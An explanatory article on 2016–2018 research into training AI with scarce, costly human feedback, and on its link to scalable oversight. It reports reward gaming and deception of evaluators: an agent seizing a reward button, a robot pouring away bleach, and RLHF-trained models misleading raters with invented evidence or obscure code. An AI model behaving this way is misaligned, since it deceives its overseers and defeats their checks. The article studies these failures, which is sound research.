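# Learning from costly human feedback: the Oxford and Ought experiments of 2016–2018 and their relation to scalable oversight

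## What was the problem of costly human feedback, and who worked on it?

Human feedback is any evaluation by a person that developers use to train a machine, such as a score, a comparison between two answers, or an approval. It lets a machine learn tasks for which nobody can write down in advance what a good result is. It also takes time and money, and tends to take more of both as tasks get harder, because difficult work takes longer to judge. Between 2016 and 2018, a few researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), some of them together with the non-profit Ought, studied how a machine can learn when feedback is expensive and therefore scarce. In one line of work, a learning program received a penalty for every evaluation it saw, so it had to estimate which evaluations were worth the penalty. In the other, the researchers collected quick guesses and careful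 judgments from people and tried to use the guesses to predict the careful judgments.

### Rewards, bandits and labels

Suppose a hospital uses a software assistant to write short notes on new drugs. A pharmacist needs two hours to check each note against the clinical trials it cites and score it from 0 to 10. Scoring a thousand notes would take her 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Here the reward is the pharmacist's score. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. *Active One-shot Learning* (2017) states the usual aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted future rewards. "Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. The agent maximises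 the average of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The simplest case is the bandit, named after the slot machine. Say the assistant has three methods of writing a note. Each has an average score that nobody knows at the start, and today's choice of method doesn't affect tomorrow's note. The assistant may still never discover a better method if it sticks with the one that has done best so far, but if it keeps experimenting, the hospital gets worse notes in the meantime.

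Often, though, actions have later effects, and the standard model is then the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, each action yields a reward and leads to a new state, which determines what can happen next. Writing a single note can be modeled as an MDP in which the assistant picks search terms, then chooses which trials to read, then drafts. The state is whatever the assistant has gathered so far. If it searches carelessly, it ends up with the wrong trials, and the note will be poor even if it is well drafted.

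Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action, without any human effort. This is false when the pharmacist has to provide the feedback, and other branches of machine learning had long dealt with a similar shortage. In supervised learning, a program studies examples with the right answers, or labels, attached, such as old notes with their scores, and learns to predict the labels of new ones. Every training example needs a label, so the pharmacist has to check them all. Active learning reduces her work by letting the program pick which notes she checks, preferably those whose scores it finds hardest to guess. Similarly, the image classifier in *Active One-shot Learning* sees the true label only when it requests it, and it loses points for both requests and wrong predictions. Semi-supervised learning supplements a few labelled examples with many unlabelled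 ones. From fifty scored notes and ten thousand unscored ones, a program can learn which notes resemble each other and guess that similar notes deserve similar scores.

The idea of combining these methods with reinforcement learning was circulating at the time. Krishnamurthy's (2016) university seminar, *Interactive Machine Learning*, taught active learning, bandits and reinforcement learning together because in each of them the algorithm makes decisions about data collection and can often get by with much less data. The Oxford researchers formalised the combination as active reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees a reward only if it pays a fixed query cost. Rewards it does not see still count towards its total, just as a note can be good or bad for the hospital even if nobody checks it.

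Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that an active learner asks questions to estimate the rewards accurately, whereas their agent asks them only to act well. If the assistant's third method is clearly worse than the other two, the agent gains nothing by asking the pharmacist exactly how much worse.

### Why a person has to do the scoring

In his January 2017 talk *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Owain Evans, the FHI researcher who took part in both lines of work, described three ways to tell a reinforcement learning agent what it should do (Evans, 2017). A person can write the reward by hand before learning starts, let the agent learn from human demonstrations, or provide rewards while the agent acts.

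A hand-written reward takes almost no effort to apply once it exists. Writing one is easy for a board game but not for many other tasks, such as Krueger and colleagues' examples of driving in a busy city and holding a conversation. People understand the goals of these tasks through broad concepts such as "safety" and "enjoyment", which a programmer would have to translate into a formula for an agent that lacks them. The hospital would have the same trouble. If it rewarded the assistant for every trial it cites, the assistant would learn to cite trials whether or not they were relevant. If it penalised length, the assistant might cut the warnings about side effects first.

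Demonstrations remove the need for the formula, but someone has to produce them, and the pharmacist would need longer to write a good note than to check one. Demonstrations include people's mistakes as well as their skill, and this mattered a good deal in the history of this work.

The remaining option is for a person to evaluate the agent's actions as it goes along. Krueger and colleagues note that this saves work, because the person has to assign rewards only to the actions and situations that occur, not to every possible one. It can still be expensive. In their example, an agent selects treatments in a clinical trial, and the rewards are the patients' outcomes, which the hospital learns only through costly medical tests. Good feedback from the users of a web application may be costly too. They add that a person who must answer without delay has to be on call, so time spent waiting also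 counts as work.

The second line of work dealt with even slower evaluations. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) distinguish fast judgments, which take a person roughly 30 seconds or less, from slow judgments, which may require long reasoning, research, experiments or discussion with others. Their examples of slow judgments include a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination and a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a short account of the same project, puts the time needed for one such label at up to five hours. At that rate, a million labels would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of one person's full-time work. Machine learning at the time worked best with large sets of labelled examples, which were impractical to collect for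 the tasks that most needed careful judgment.

Active learning and semi-supervised learning each offer a partial remedy. Evans's slides on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, relate the problem to semi-supervised learning because most of the training examples lack the target label, a slow judgment. Those examples do have fast judgments, which are noisy and sometimes biased, so the problem is also one of weak supervision, or learning from poor-quality labels.

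### The institute and the non-profit

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by its long-standing member Sandberg (2024), dates the first hires for technical AI safety to 2011 and 2012. Technical AI work remained a small part of the institute, which had around 24 people at the end of 2016, including associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Stuart Armstrong worked with the company DeepMind on agents that people can safely interrupt. Jan Leike, a specialist in the theory of reinforcement learning, arrived in 2016 and soon moved to DeepMind while remaining an FHI associate. Evans, who had a doctorate in philosophy from MIT and had worked there on probabilistic computing, ran an internship programme that produced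 much of the practical work. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher in Montreal, collaborated as an outside consultant. Researchers from FHI and DeepMind met every week. In the autumn of 2016, FHI reported that Leike and Evans were working with people at Stanford, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain on a reward problem in semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

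Ought was the project of Andreas Stuhlmüller, who came from a Stanford laboratory that studied computation and cognition. Its stated mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Evans already listed Stuhlmüller under both Stanford and Ought in January 2017, but the organisation had little money until May 2018, when the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000. The foundation's explanation of the grant, *Ought — General Support* (Open Philanthropy, 2018), relied heavily on the enthusiasm of its adviser Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also gave Ought a grant himself. The work on slow judgments had built on his 2016 blog posts. The field was small, and the foundation's investigator for the grant, Daniel Dewey, was one of FHI's first two technical safety hires. Ought (2023) later announced that it had spun off Elicit as a separate company,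 to which it sold its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff.

### One grant and its change of subject

Both lines of work drew on the same funding. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, opened a grant programme for AI safety with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The programme attracted nearly 300 applicants, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). In the first round, 37 researchers shared $6.5 million, according to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Evans was the principal investigator on one of the awards, $227,212 for a project titled "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* gives the award's term as 2015 to 2018 and names Stuhlmüller as his partner on the project.

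The proposal was about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. Its abstract, which the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* preserves, does not mention the cost of feedback. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose the best available action apart from random slips. Evans and Stuhlmüller objected that people make systematic errors, such as procrastinating, giving in to impulses, holding false beliefs and planning only a few steps ahead. One of Evans's examples is a person who smokes every week but wishes to quit. An algorithm that assumes near-optimal choices will infer that this person prefers to smoke.

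The first papers addressed this problem directly. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, FLI's progress page on the grant, describes how Evans and his co-authors built ignorance and time inconsistency into their model of the person. With this model, their algorithm recovered the true preferences in small simulated worlds. The team also surveyed hundreds of people online, who explained the same behaviour in the same terms and drew similar conclusions about what the person wanted. A companion paper showed that an algorithm without such a model can make arbitrarily large errors, even in simple everyday situations.

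If people's immediate choices are a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection, one can model the errors and subtract them, as these papers did, or ask people to reflect and train on their answers. The second approach needs no theory of human error, but the feedback is slow and costly to collect. Evans and colleagues drew a similar connection between the preference papers and costly feedback in 2018, when they cited both papers to support the claim that a machine that imitates human decisions is promising only if it imitates deliberate ones.

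A page that Kumar published on 30 September 2016 lists "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals", by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Krueger, among its continuing projects. The three wanted to automate a person's considered judgment. Because extensive deliberation is expensive, the system would have to learn from "cheaper proxies and by Active Learning", meaning from inexpensive measurements that correlate with the judgment and from a few well-chosen questions. Their immediate aim was to devise concrete problems with these features, formulate them as machine learning problems, and hand them to other researchers. They named active learning in an online setting and semi-supervised learning as the nearest existing fields.

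The short description included both ideas that later went into separate papers. It is unclear how far the project was ever a single piece of work. Future of Humanity Institute news for the same three months says Evans was working on two papers, including one about an agent that must request its reward at a cost, with Krueger and Leike among the collaborators. That paper may already have been a separate project when the page went up. The acknowledgements do point to a common origin. Krueger and colleagues and Evans and colleagues both credit FLI grant 2015-144846. Krueger and colleagues also thank Stuhlmüller, who was not one of their co-authors, and Evans and colleagues thank Krueger, who was not one of theirs.

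### The main works, 2016 to 2018

Krueger, Evans, Leike and Salvatier presented the first active reinforcement learning paper in December 2016, at a workshop on interactive machine learning at the NeurIPS conference (then NIPS). NeurIPS's *Poster Spotlight Talks 1* lists it among the short talks. They put it on the preprint server arXiv only in 2020, so its arXiv date makes it look two years newer than its sequel.

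- **September 2016:** FLI publishes the description of "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals".
- **December 2016:** Krueger and his co-authors present "Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost". At the same workshop Abel, Evans, Salvatier and Stuhlmüller present "Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning", on ways for a person to guide an agent whatever its design.
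- **July 2017:** Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans release "Trial without Error", in which a person blocks an agent's catastrophic actions during training.
- **December 2017:** Evans reports early results on slow judgments at a NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI, in the talk *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment*.
- **March 2018:** Schulze and Evans release "Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search", the sequel to the 2016 paper.
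- **July 2018:** FHI and Ought publish the technical report "Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning", together with its data and code.

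## Why train on expensive judgments when cheap ones are available?

The hospital could train its assistant without the pharmacist. Doctors who open a drug note could click a button to mark it as useful, and a large hospital might collect more clicks in a month than she could produce scores in a year. In his 2017 slides, Evans gave several examples of such cheap signals, among them advertising revenue, a stock price and a person's quick judgment. They cost little and suit standard machine learning methods. Evans and Christiano nevertheless wanted to train on slow judgments, for reasons that come down to four claims:

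1. People want an AI system to act in ways they would approve of after careful thought.
2. Cheap signals agree with that approval at first, but the two diverge when training pushes the signal hard enough.
3. It is easier to make an expensive evaluation trustworthy than a cheap one.
4. Developers can afford expensive evaluations only if the system learns from few of them. Feedback efficiency, the performance that a training method gets from a given amount of human feedback, therefore limits how careful the evaluation can be.

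The fourth claim is mostly arithmetic. A year of the pharmacist's time allows 72 seconds for each note if the assistant needs 100,000 scores, or her full two hours if it needs 1,000.

Christiano explained in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital, why developers can't collect human feedback just once. Researchers can use one set of labeled photographs to train many image classifiers, but a score for an assistant's answer applies only to that answer, and as the assistant changes, it produces new answers that need new scores. In *AI control on cheap*, another Arbital essay, Christiano noted, though, that the slow evaluation serves only to gather training data, so a system in normal use never has to wait for it.

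Evans added the condition that a system trained on slow judgments should be competitive with one trained on signals such as clicks. By this he meant that it should run at a similar speed, need a training set of similar size and not take twenty times longer to train. Otherwise developers would have a strong incentive to keep using clicks.

### Approval after careful thought

Evans's slides describe an agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. The person would consider progress on the task, safety constraints and long-term effects. Evans himself raised the objection that the agent could aim for the truth instead. He answered that the judgments of most interest depend on preferences, which are neither true nor false. One such judgment is whether a drug note puts enough emphasis on a rare side effect.

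Five days of thought will not make two pharmacists agree about emphasis, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts. People can also reason their way into a mistake, and in the team's own pilot data extra time did not reliably make people more accurate. But the argument requires only that considered judgments be better than quick ones. Evans's reluctant smoker, for example, judges her own interests better on reflection than when she lights up.

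### How cheap signals come apart from approval

Christiano's example is a reward button. A person watches an agent work and presses the button when the work is good, and the agent learns to do whatever leads to presses. While the agent is weak, it can get presses only by doing the work well. A more capable agent might instead make bad work look good, pressure the person, or take control of the button and press it itself. The number of presses would then no longer be evidence of good work, although someone who spent a day investigating would notice that something had gone wrong.

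*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of practical research problems that Christiano co-wrote, gives a more ordinary example. A cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach consumption is a decent measure of its work. But if the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

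This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose that 95 out of 100 possible drug notes get clicks in proportion to their quality, and the other five are wrong but so confidently written that they get the most clicks. Clicks predict quality well across all 100 notes, but a system trained to get as many clicks as possible will learn to produce the five wrong ones. Training favors outputs with the highest signal, so it tends to find those whose quality the signal overstates.

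Evans wrote that the two "will ultimately diverge", which leaves open when the divergence would begin. If it began only after far more training than anyone intended to do, clicks would be good enough. Finding out when it begins requires looking at experiments.

### Experiments on language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts those evaluations, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this process improves answers or only makes them look better to a person in a hurry.

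They used two tasks for which they could determine the right answer. In the first, a model read a passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They rewarded a program only for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

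The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to evaluate output from before and after RLHF. The evaluators didn't know which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer, students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong output accepted, before and after RLHF |
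|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The evaluators approved more output because they accepted more wrong output. The trained question-answering model defended its wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence. It also kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators were putting in less effort and found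 that the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds against 540, but still made more mistakes.

The question-answering half has a serious problem, which makes this a less clean demonstration of the second claim than it looks. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model saw them in training. In roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models, which did not see the passage at all, could reward only how convincing an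 argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only this one set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

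Wen's team defended the design in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that training software commonly cuts long texts. They also wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check a long source. The second point fairly describes hurried people, but the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and did not mention the missing passages.

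The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people to this extent, but it does less damage to the argument about cheap signals. Scores given without reading the passage are about as cheap as scores can be, and training on them made answers more persuasive but not more accurate. Accuracy improved when the experiment was repeated with the passage, but the repeat gave it to both the language model and the reward model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better evaluation. The programming result holds up better. The code also cut about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of that effect.

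*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divergence with a different design. Its shopping chatbot had access to every product's features, but the customer did not. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution she needed. Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two chatbots.

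The shoppers' immediate ratings were almost the same, 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. Once the shoppers learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65 while the second's stayed at 3.71. On a scale from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, the first chatbot's customers averaged −0.16 and the second's averaged 0.43. Real people tested the chatbots, but the training feedback did not come from real people, so the study is limited evidence about human raters. It does show that an immediate rating can miss nearly all of a large difference in quality.

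In a well-known commercial case, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, among other sources. Even Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice. Their doubts are about paid evaluators and how strong the effect is in normal training.

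### Can a careful evaluator be fooled as well?

The third claim rests on the fact that an evaluator with two hours can do everything that an evaluator with one minute can do, and can then read the sources, run more tests, ask a colleague or check whether someone has tampered with the button. But a persuasive system may also have two hours to influence her, and there are some errors she can't detect however long she looks. Evans conceded that some of the expert labels in his own data were wrong.

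One row of Wen and colleagues' results seems to support this objection. The reward model trained on untimed judgments did no better than the one trained on Chatbot Arena data, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with either. However, the untimed judges had sources of information that the reward model lacked. Training used the reward model's imitation of their careful judgment, and because the model scored the argument without the passage, the benefit of that care was lost.

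A better test is a model that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, using labels from untimed people and full test sets. This model gave more correct answers, and when it was wrong it misled the evaluators far less often. That supports the third claim, at least for tasks with a known right answer. For tasks without one, the researcher has no independent way to check whether the careful evaluators have been fooled.

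Liang and colleagues' result also suggests that a trustworthy evaluation need not be slow. Their better ratings came from evaluators who knew more but had not spent hours deliberating. Time is useful mostly because it lets a person find things out, and a simulation may be able to provide the same information in seconds. Where even a slow evaluator cannot find out enough, efficiency alone doesn't help. Christiano later proposed iterated amplification, which is meant to help the evaluator instead.

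### Learning from a few labelled episodes

If careful evaluations are worth having, the practical problem is to learn from only a few of them. Christiano described this problem in a May 2016 essay, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning". An agent acts in a series of episodes, each a separate attempt at a task, such as writing one drug note. It sees its reward in only a small fraction of the episodes, but its performance counts in all of them. In the random version of the problem, the episodes that get a reward label are picked at random, while in the active version the agent chooses when to ask for one.

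To compare agents, Christiano proposed the score N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes an agent needs to learn the task and F is the number of those episodes that someone labels. A lower score is better. Imagine two agents that end up equally good:

- The first learns in 10,000 episodes, 400 of them labelled. Its score is 10,000 + 400,000 = 410,000.
- The second needs 100,000 episodes but only 100 labels. Its score is 100,000 + 100,000 = 200,000.

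The second agent wins, even though it practises ten times as long, because the score counts each label as 1,000 episodes. If a label counted as fewer than 300 episodes, the first agent would win. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that needed a label in each of 10,000 episodes would score just over ten million.

The random version has an advantage that the score doesn't measure. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, describes a scheme that randomly selects decisions for evaluation after the system has made them. If the system cannot predict the selection, the evaluated decisions are a fair sample of all its decisions, so a system that behaves well on those must behave well on the rest. Christiano thought this precaution excessive in most cases. An agent that picks its own questions can learn from fewer labels, but it loses this guarantee because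 the episodes it asks about may differ systematically from the others.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared a month later, in June 2016, and named the wider problem "scalable oversight". Amodei and colleagues used the term for cases in which the designer has a good way to evaluate the system but lacks the resources to use it often. They separated these from cases in which the designer has written down the wrong objective. In their example of a cleaning robot, the real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Training relies on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The definition assumes that the detailed inspection would be enough to judge the robot's work. Researchers have since used the term more broadly, to include systems whose output people may be unable to check at all.

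"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took semi-supervised reinforcement learning from Christiano's essay as a way to study the problem, and called the active version the most interesting. It suggested as a baseline an agent that ignores all unlabelled episodes and so learns very slowly. A better agent would learn which easily obtained signals predict the real reward, and under what conditions. The robot might discover that asking "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for the long inspection, and later that looking for dirt is an easier one.

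Amodei and colleagues argued that, as a side benefit, the robot would have a reason to be transparent. Hiding a mess under the rug would please the user, but the user's reaction would no longer track the real reward, and the robot would lose its best source of easily obtained information. This argument seems optimistic. It works only if the occasional detailed inspection includes lifting the rug, so it depends on the third claim.

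They also proposed training a model on the labelled episodes to predict the reward, then using its predictions for the unlabelled ones. This saves a lot of labour, but the predicted reward is itself a cheap signal, and an agent trained on it can exploit its errors. They suggested giving less weight to uncertain predictions. Other methods avoid the problem by using the unlabelled episodes only to learn how the environment behaves, which requires no reward.

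Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, soon presented what they believed was the first practical algorithm for the problem, in simulated robot control. They divided the labels differently, giving their agent every reward in a few environments and none in the others, as a self-driving car might train with full feedback on a closed course and without it on public roads. The agent first learned to do well where it had rewards, then used its own successful behaviour as a demonstration to infer the reward elsewhere. This worked better than fitting a reward model to the labelled environments alone, which suggests that agents can learn something useful from unlabelled experience.

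### Correcting cheap labels with expensive ones

Evans wanted to keep the cheap signals. In his slides, they make up for the shortage of careful labels during training and help the trained system with questions it could not reason through alone. The difficulty is using them without adopting their errors, a problem Christiano had addressed in another essay, "Semi-supervised learning from side information" (February 2016).

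Suppose a developer can collect labels z¹, z², …, zⁿ, each more expensive than the one before. For a drug note, z¹ could be a doctor's click, z² a pharmacist's opinion after thirty seconds, and z³ her score after two hours. Christiano proposed training a chain of predictors, each of which learns from the next label up. The developer has plenty of clicks, and can use a moderate number of quick opinions to learn how to predict those opinions from clicks, and a small number of full checks to learn how to predict their results from quick opinions.

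Any of these predictors may be biased. To remove the bias, let y be the expensive label, f the cheap prediction of it, and ε the probability that someone collects y in a given case. When nobody collects y, the system trains on f. When somebody does, it trains on

f + (y − f)/ε.

Dividing by ε makes each correction large enough to account for all the cases that nobody checked. On average the training target is f + ε × (y − f)/ε, which equals y, so the target is unbiased however bad f is.

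A single target can still be far from the average. The variance, which measures this spread, is (y − f)² × (1 − ε)/ε. If the pharmacist checks one note in twenty, ε = 0.05 and a thousand notes take her 100 hours instead of 2,000. For a note that deserves y = 1, having no prediction amounts to setting f = 0. The target is then 20 in one case out of twenty and 0 otherwise, with an average of 1 and a variance of 19. With the prediction f = 0.8, the target is 4.8 in one case out of twenty and 0.8 otherwise. The average is still 1, but the variance falls to 0.76, which is 25 times smaller and gives the system a less noisy signal without extra work for the pharmacist.

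A bad note, with y = 0, might get the same prediction of 0.8 because doctors liked its confident tone. Without the prediction, the target would always be 0. Including it makes the target usually 0.8 and occasionally −15.2. The average is still correct, but the variance rises from 0 to 12.16.

Christiano claimed that adding signals of this kind can only help, but that is false for the bad note. Over a whole collection of notes, the effect depends on the mix of good and bad. A predictor that gives 0.8 to every note reduces the average variance only when more than 40 percent of them are good. The extra signal never does harm, however, if the system multiplies f by the best possible weight λ, which is zero when f is worthless.

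Statisticians later developed the same kind of correction for another purpose. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, shows how to estimate a quantity such as an average from a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes, the estimate is the average of λ × prediction over the unlabelled cases, plus the average of (label − λ × prediction) over the labelled ones. As in Christiano's scheme, the second term removes the bias of the first. But these statisticians estimate a fixed quantity, while Christiano wanted a target for a system that changes as it learns. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not come from a model fitted to the same labelled cases that are used to correct it.

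This later work also limits Christiano's rescued claim, which is nearly right when careful labels are plentiful but least reliable when they are very scarce. Somebody has to choose λ, and with few labels the choice will often be wrong. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates when the weighted method gives a worse estimate of an average than the trusted labels alone. To avoid this with normally distributed data, the correlation between predictions and labels must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 102 labels, a correlation of 0.1 is enough, but with six labels it has to reach 0.5.

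Random checks are also slow to catch rare errors, whatever the value of λ. If the assistant makes a dangerous error in one note out of a thousand and the pharmacist checks one note in twenty, she will see such an error about once in 20,000 notes. The training target is still correct on average, but the assistant may write many notes before she catches an error and corrects it.

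## When is it worth paying to see a reward?

In Christiano's correction scheme, a person checks randomly chosen cases at a rate the developer sets in advance. Krueger and colleagues instead let the agent decide in each round whether a check is worth its cost. The first half of their 2016 paper covers bandits, where a choice in one round doesn't change the options in later rounds.

Suppose the hospital's usual method always produces a drug note worth 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A new method's notes are either all worth 0.8 or all worth 0.2, with equal probability. Only the pharmacist can tell which. The assistant has n notes to write, and it loses c points each time it asks her to check one.

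If it never asks, it averages 0.5 per note with either method. If it tries the new method on the first note and asks for a check, that note is still worth 0.5 on average, but from then on the assistant can use the better method. It gets 0.8 per note if the new method is good and 0.5 if it isn't, an average of 0.65. Compared with never asking, the check gains

0.15(n − 1) − c.

With c = 3, it pays only if n exceeds 21.

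One check is enough here because each method always produces the same quality. Usually quality varies, so one observation is weak evidence and the agent has to decide how many to buy. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 trials, the two treatments' average results are almost the same. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but a standard bandit model cannot show when, because it does not include the cost of evaluations.

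### The active bandit problem

The agent has K options, which the bandit literature calls arms. Each has an unknown average reward that stays the same throughout. In each of n rounds, the agent picks an option and decides whether to pay the query cost c to see the resulting reward. The aim is to minimise the expected regret:

E[Σ(μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)]

The sum runs over all n rounds. μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, plus the total query cost.

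Rₜ includes unseen rewards. Otherwise, an agent could avoid any penalty for bad work by never asking for a check. In the drug-note example, an assistant that keeps to the old method and never asks loses 0.3 per note if the new method is good and nothing if it is bad, so its expected regret is 0.15n. With one check, the expected regret is c + 0.15. When c = 3, the two are equal at n = 21, as before.

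The formula also puts the pharmacist's time and the quality of the notes on one scale. Setting c = 3 means that two hours of her time are worth as much as three perfect notes, and someone at the hospital has to make that judgment. A hard limit on the number of checks would make that judgment unnecessary, and other researchers have studied bandits with such limits. But an agent with a fixed number of checks has no reason to leave any unused, even when further checks are worth little.

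Krueger and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways. The agent sees a reward immediately after paying for it, and it can ask only about the action it has just taken, not about earlier or hypothetical ones. They defended the second restriction for cases in which the person can observe something the agent can't, since the person may then need to see the actual situation to judge it. The model also assumes that the revealed reward is correct, so it doesn't cover cases in which a persuasive note has fooled the evaluator.

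### Why regret grows faster when looking costs money

Suppose two options differ by Δ in average reward, and individual rewards vary a lot. The error in an average of m observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell the options apart, and four times as many if the difference is halved.

In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees every reward for free and loses only Δ, the gap in average reward, each time it tries the worse option. Telling the two options apart takes about 1/Δ² tries, so the agent loses about 1/Δ in total. If it picks one without testing and is wrong, it loses up to Δn over n rounds. The first loss shrinks as Δ grows while the second increases, so the worst case is where they are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, and the regret there is about √n.

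When the agent has to pay, each observation costs c however close the options are. Telling them apart now costs about c/Δ², while a wrong pick still costs Δn. These are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is then about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). Leaving out constant factors, a million rounds give the following worst cases:

| n = 1,000,000 | Ordinary bandit | Paid, c = 1 | Paid, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
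| Hardest difference Δ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Observations needed | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Cost of telling the options apart | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of a wrong pick | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

At a query cost of c = 1, paying for observations makes the worst-case regret ten times as large. Raising the query cost eightfold only doubles that regret, because the agent buys a quarter as many observations and accepts larger mistakes.

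Krueger and colleagues gave a short version of this argument but took the n^(2/3) rate from the theory of partial monitoring, rather than proving it themselves. That theory covers repeated decisions with incomplete feedback. In each round of a partial-monitoring game, the learner picks an action and an opponent picks an outcome. The learner then suffers a loss, which it may not see, and receives a signal, which may not reveal the outcome. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) sorts almost all games with two outcomes by their worst-case regret. This regret is zero in "trivial" games and grows as √n in "easy" ones, n^(2/3) in "hard" ones and n in "hopeless" ones.

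Two of their examples show what separates easy games from hard ones. An orchard can sell an apple untested or taste it, which reveals whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable. The orchard loses one unit if it sells a rotten apple or tastes a healthy one. If about half the apples are rotten, the two actions lose nearly the same amount, so the orchard can learn with almost no extra loss, and the game is easy. A spam filter can label an email as spam, label it as legitimate, or ask the user. It loses one unit for each wrong label and one for each question. If about half the emails are spam, a guess loses 0.5 on average and a question loses 1. The game is hard because asking never has the smallest loss, but only asking teaches the filter anything.

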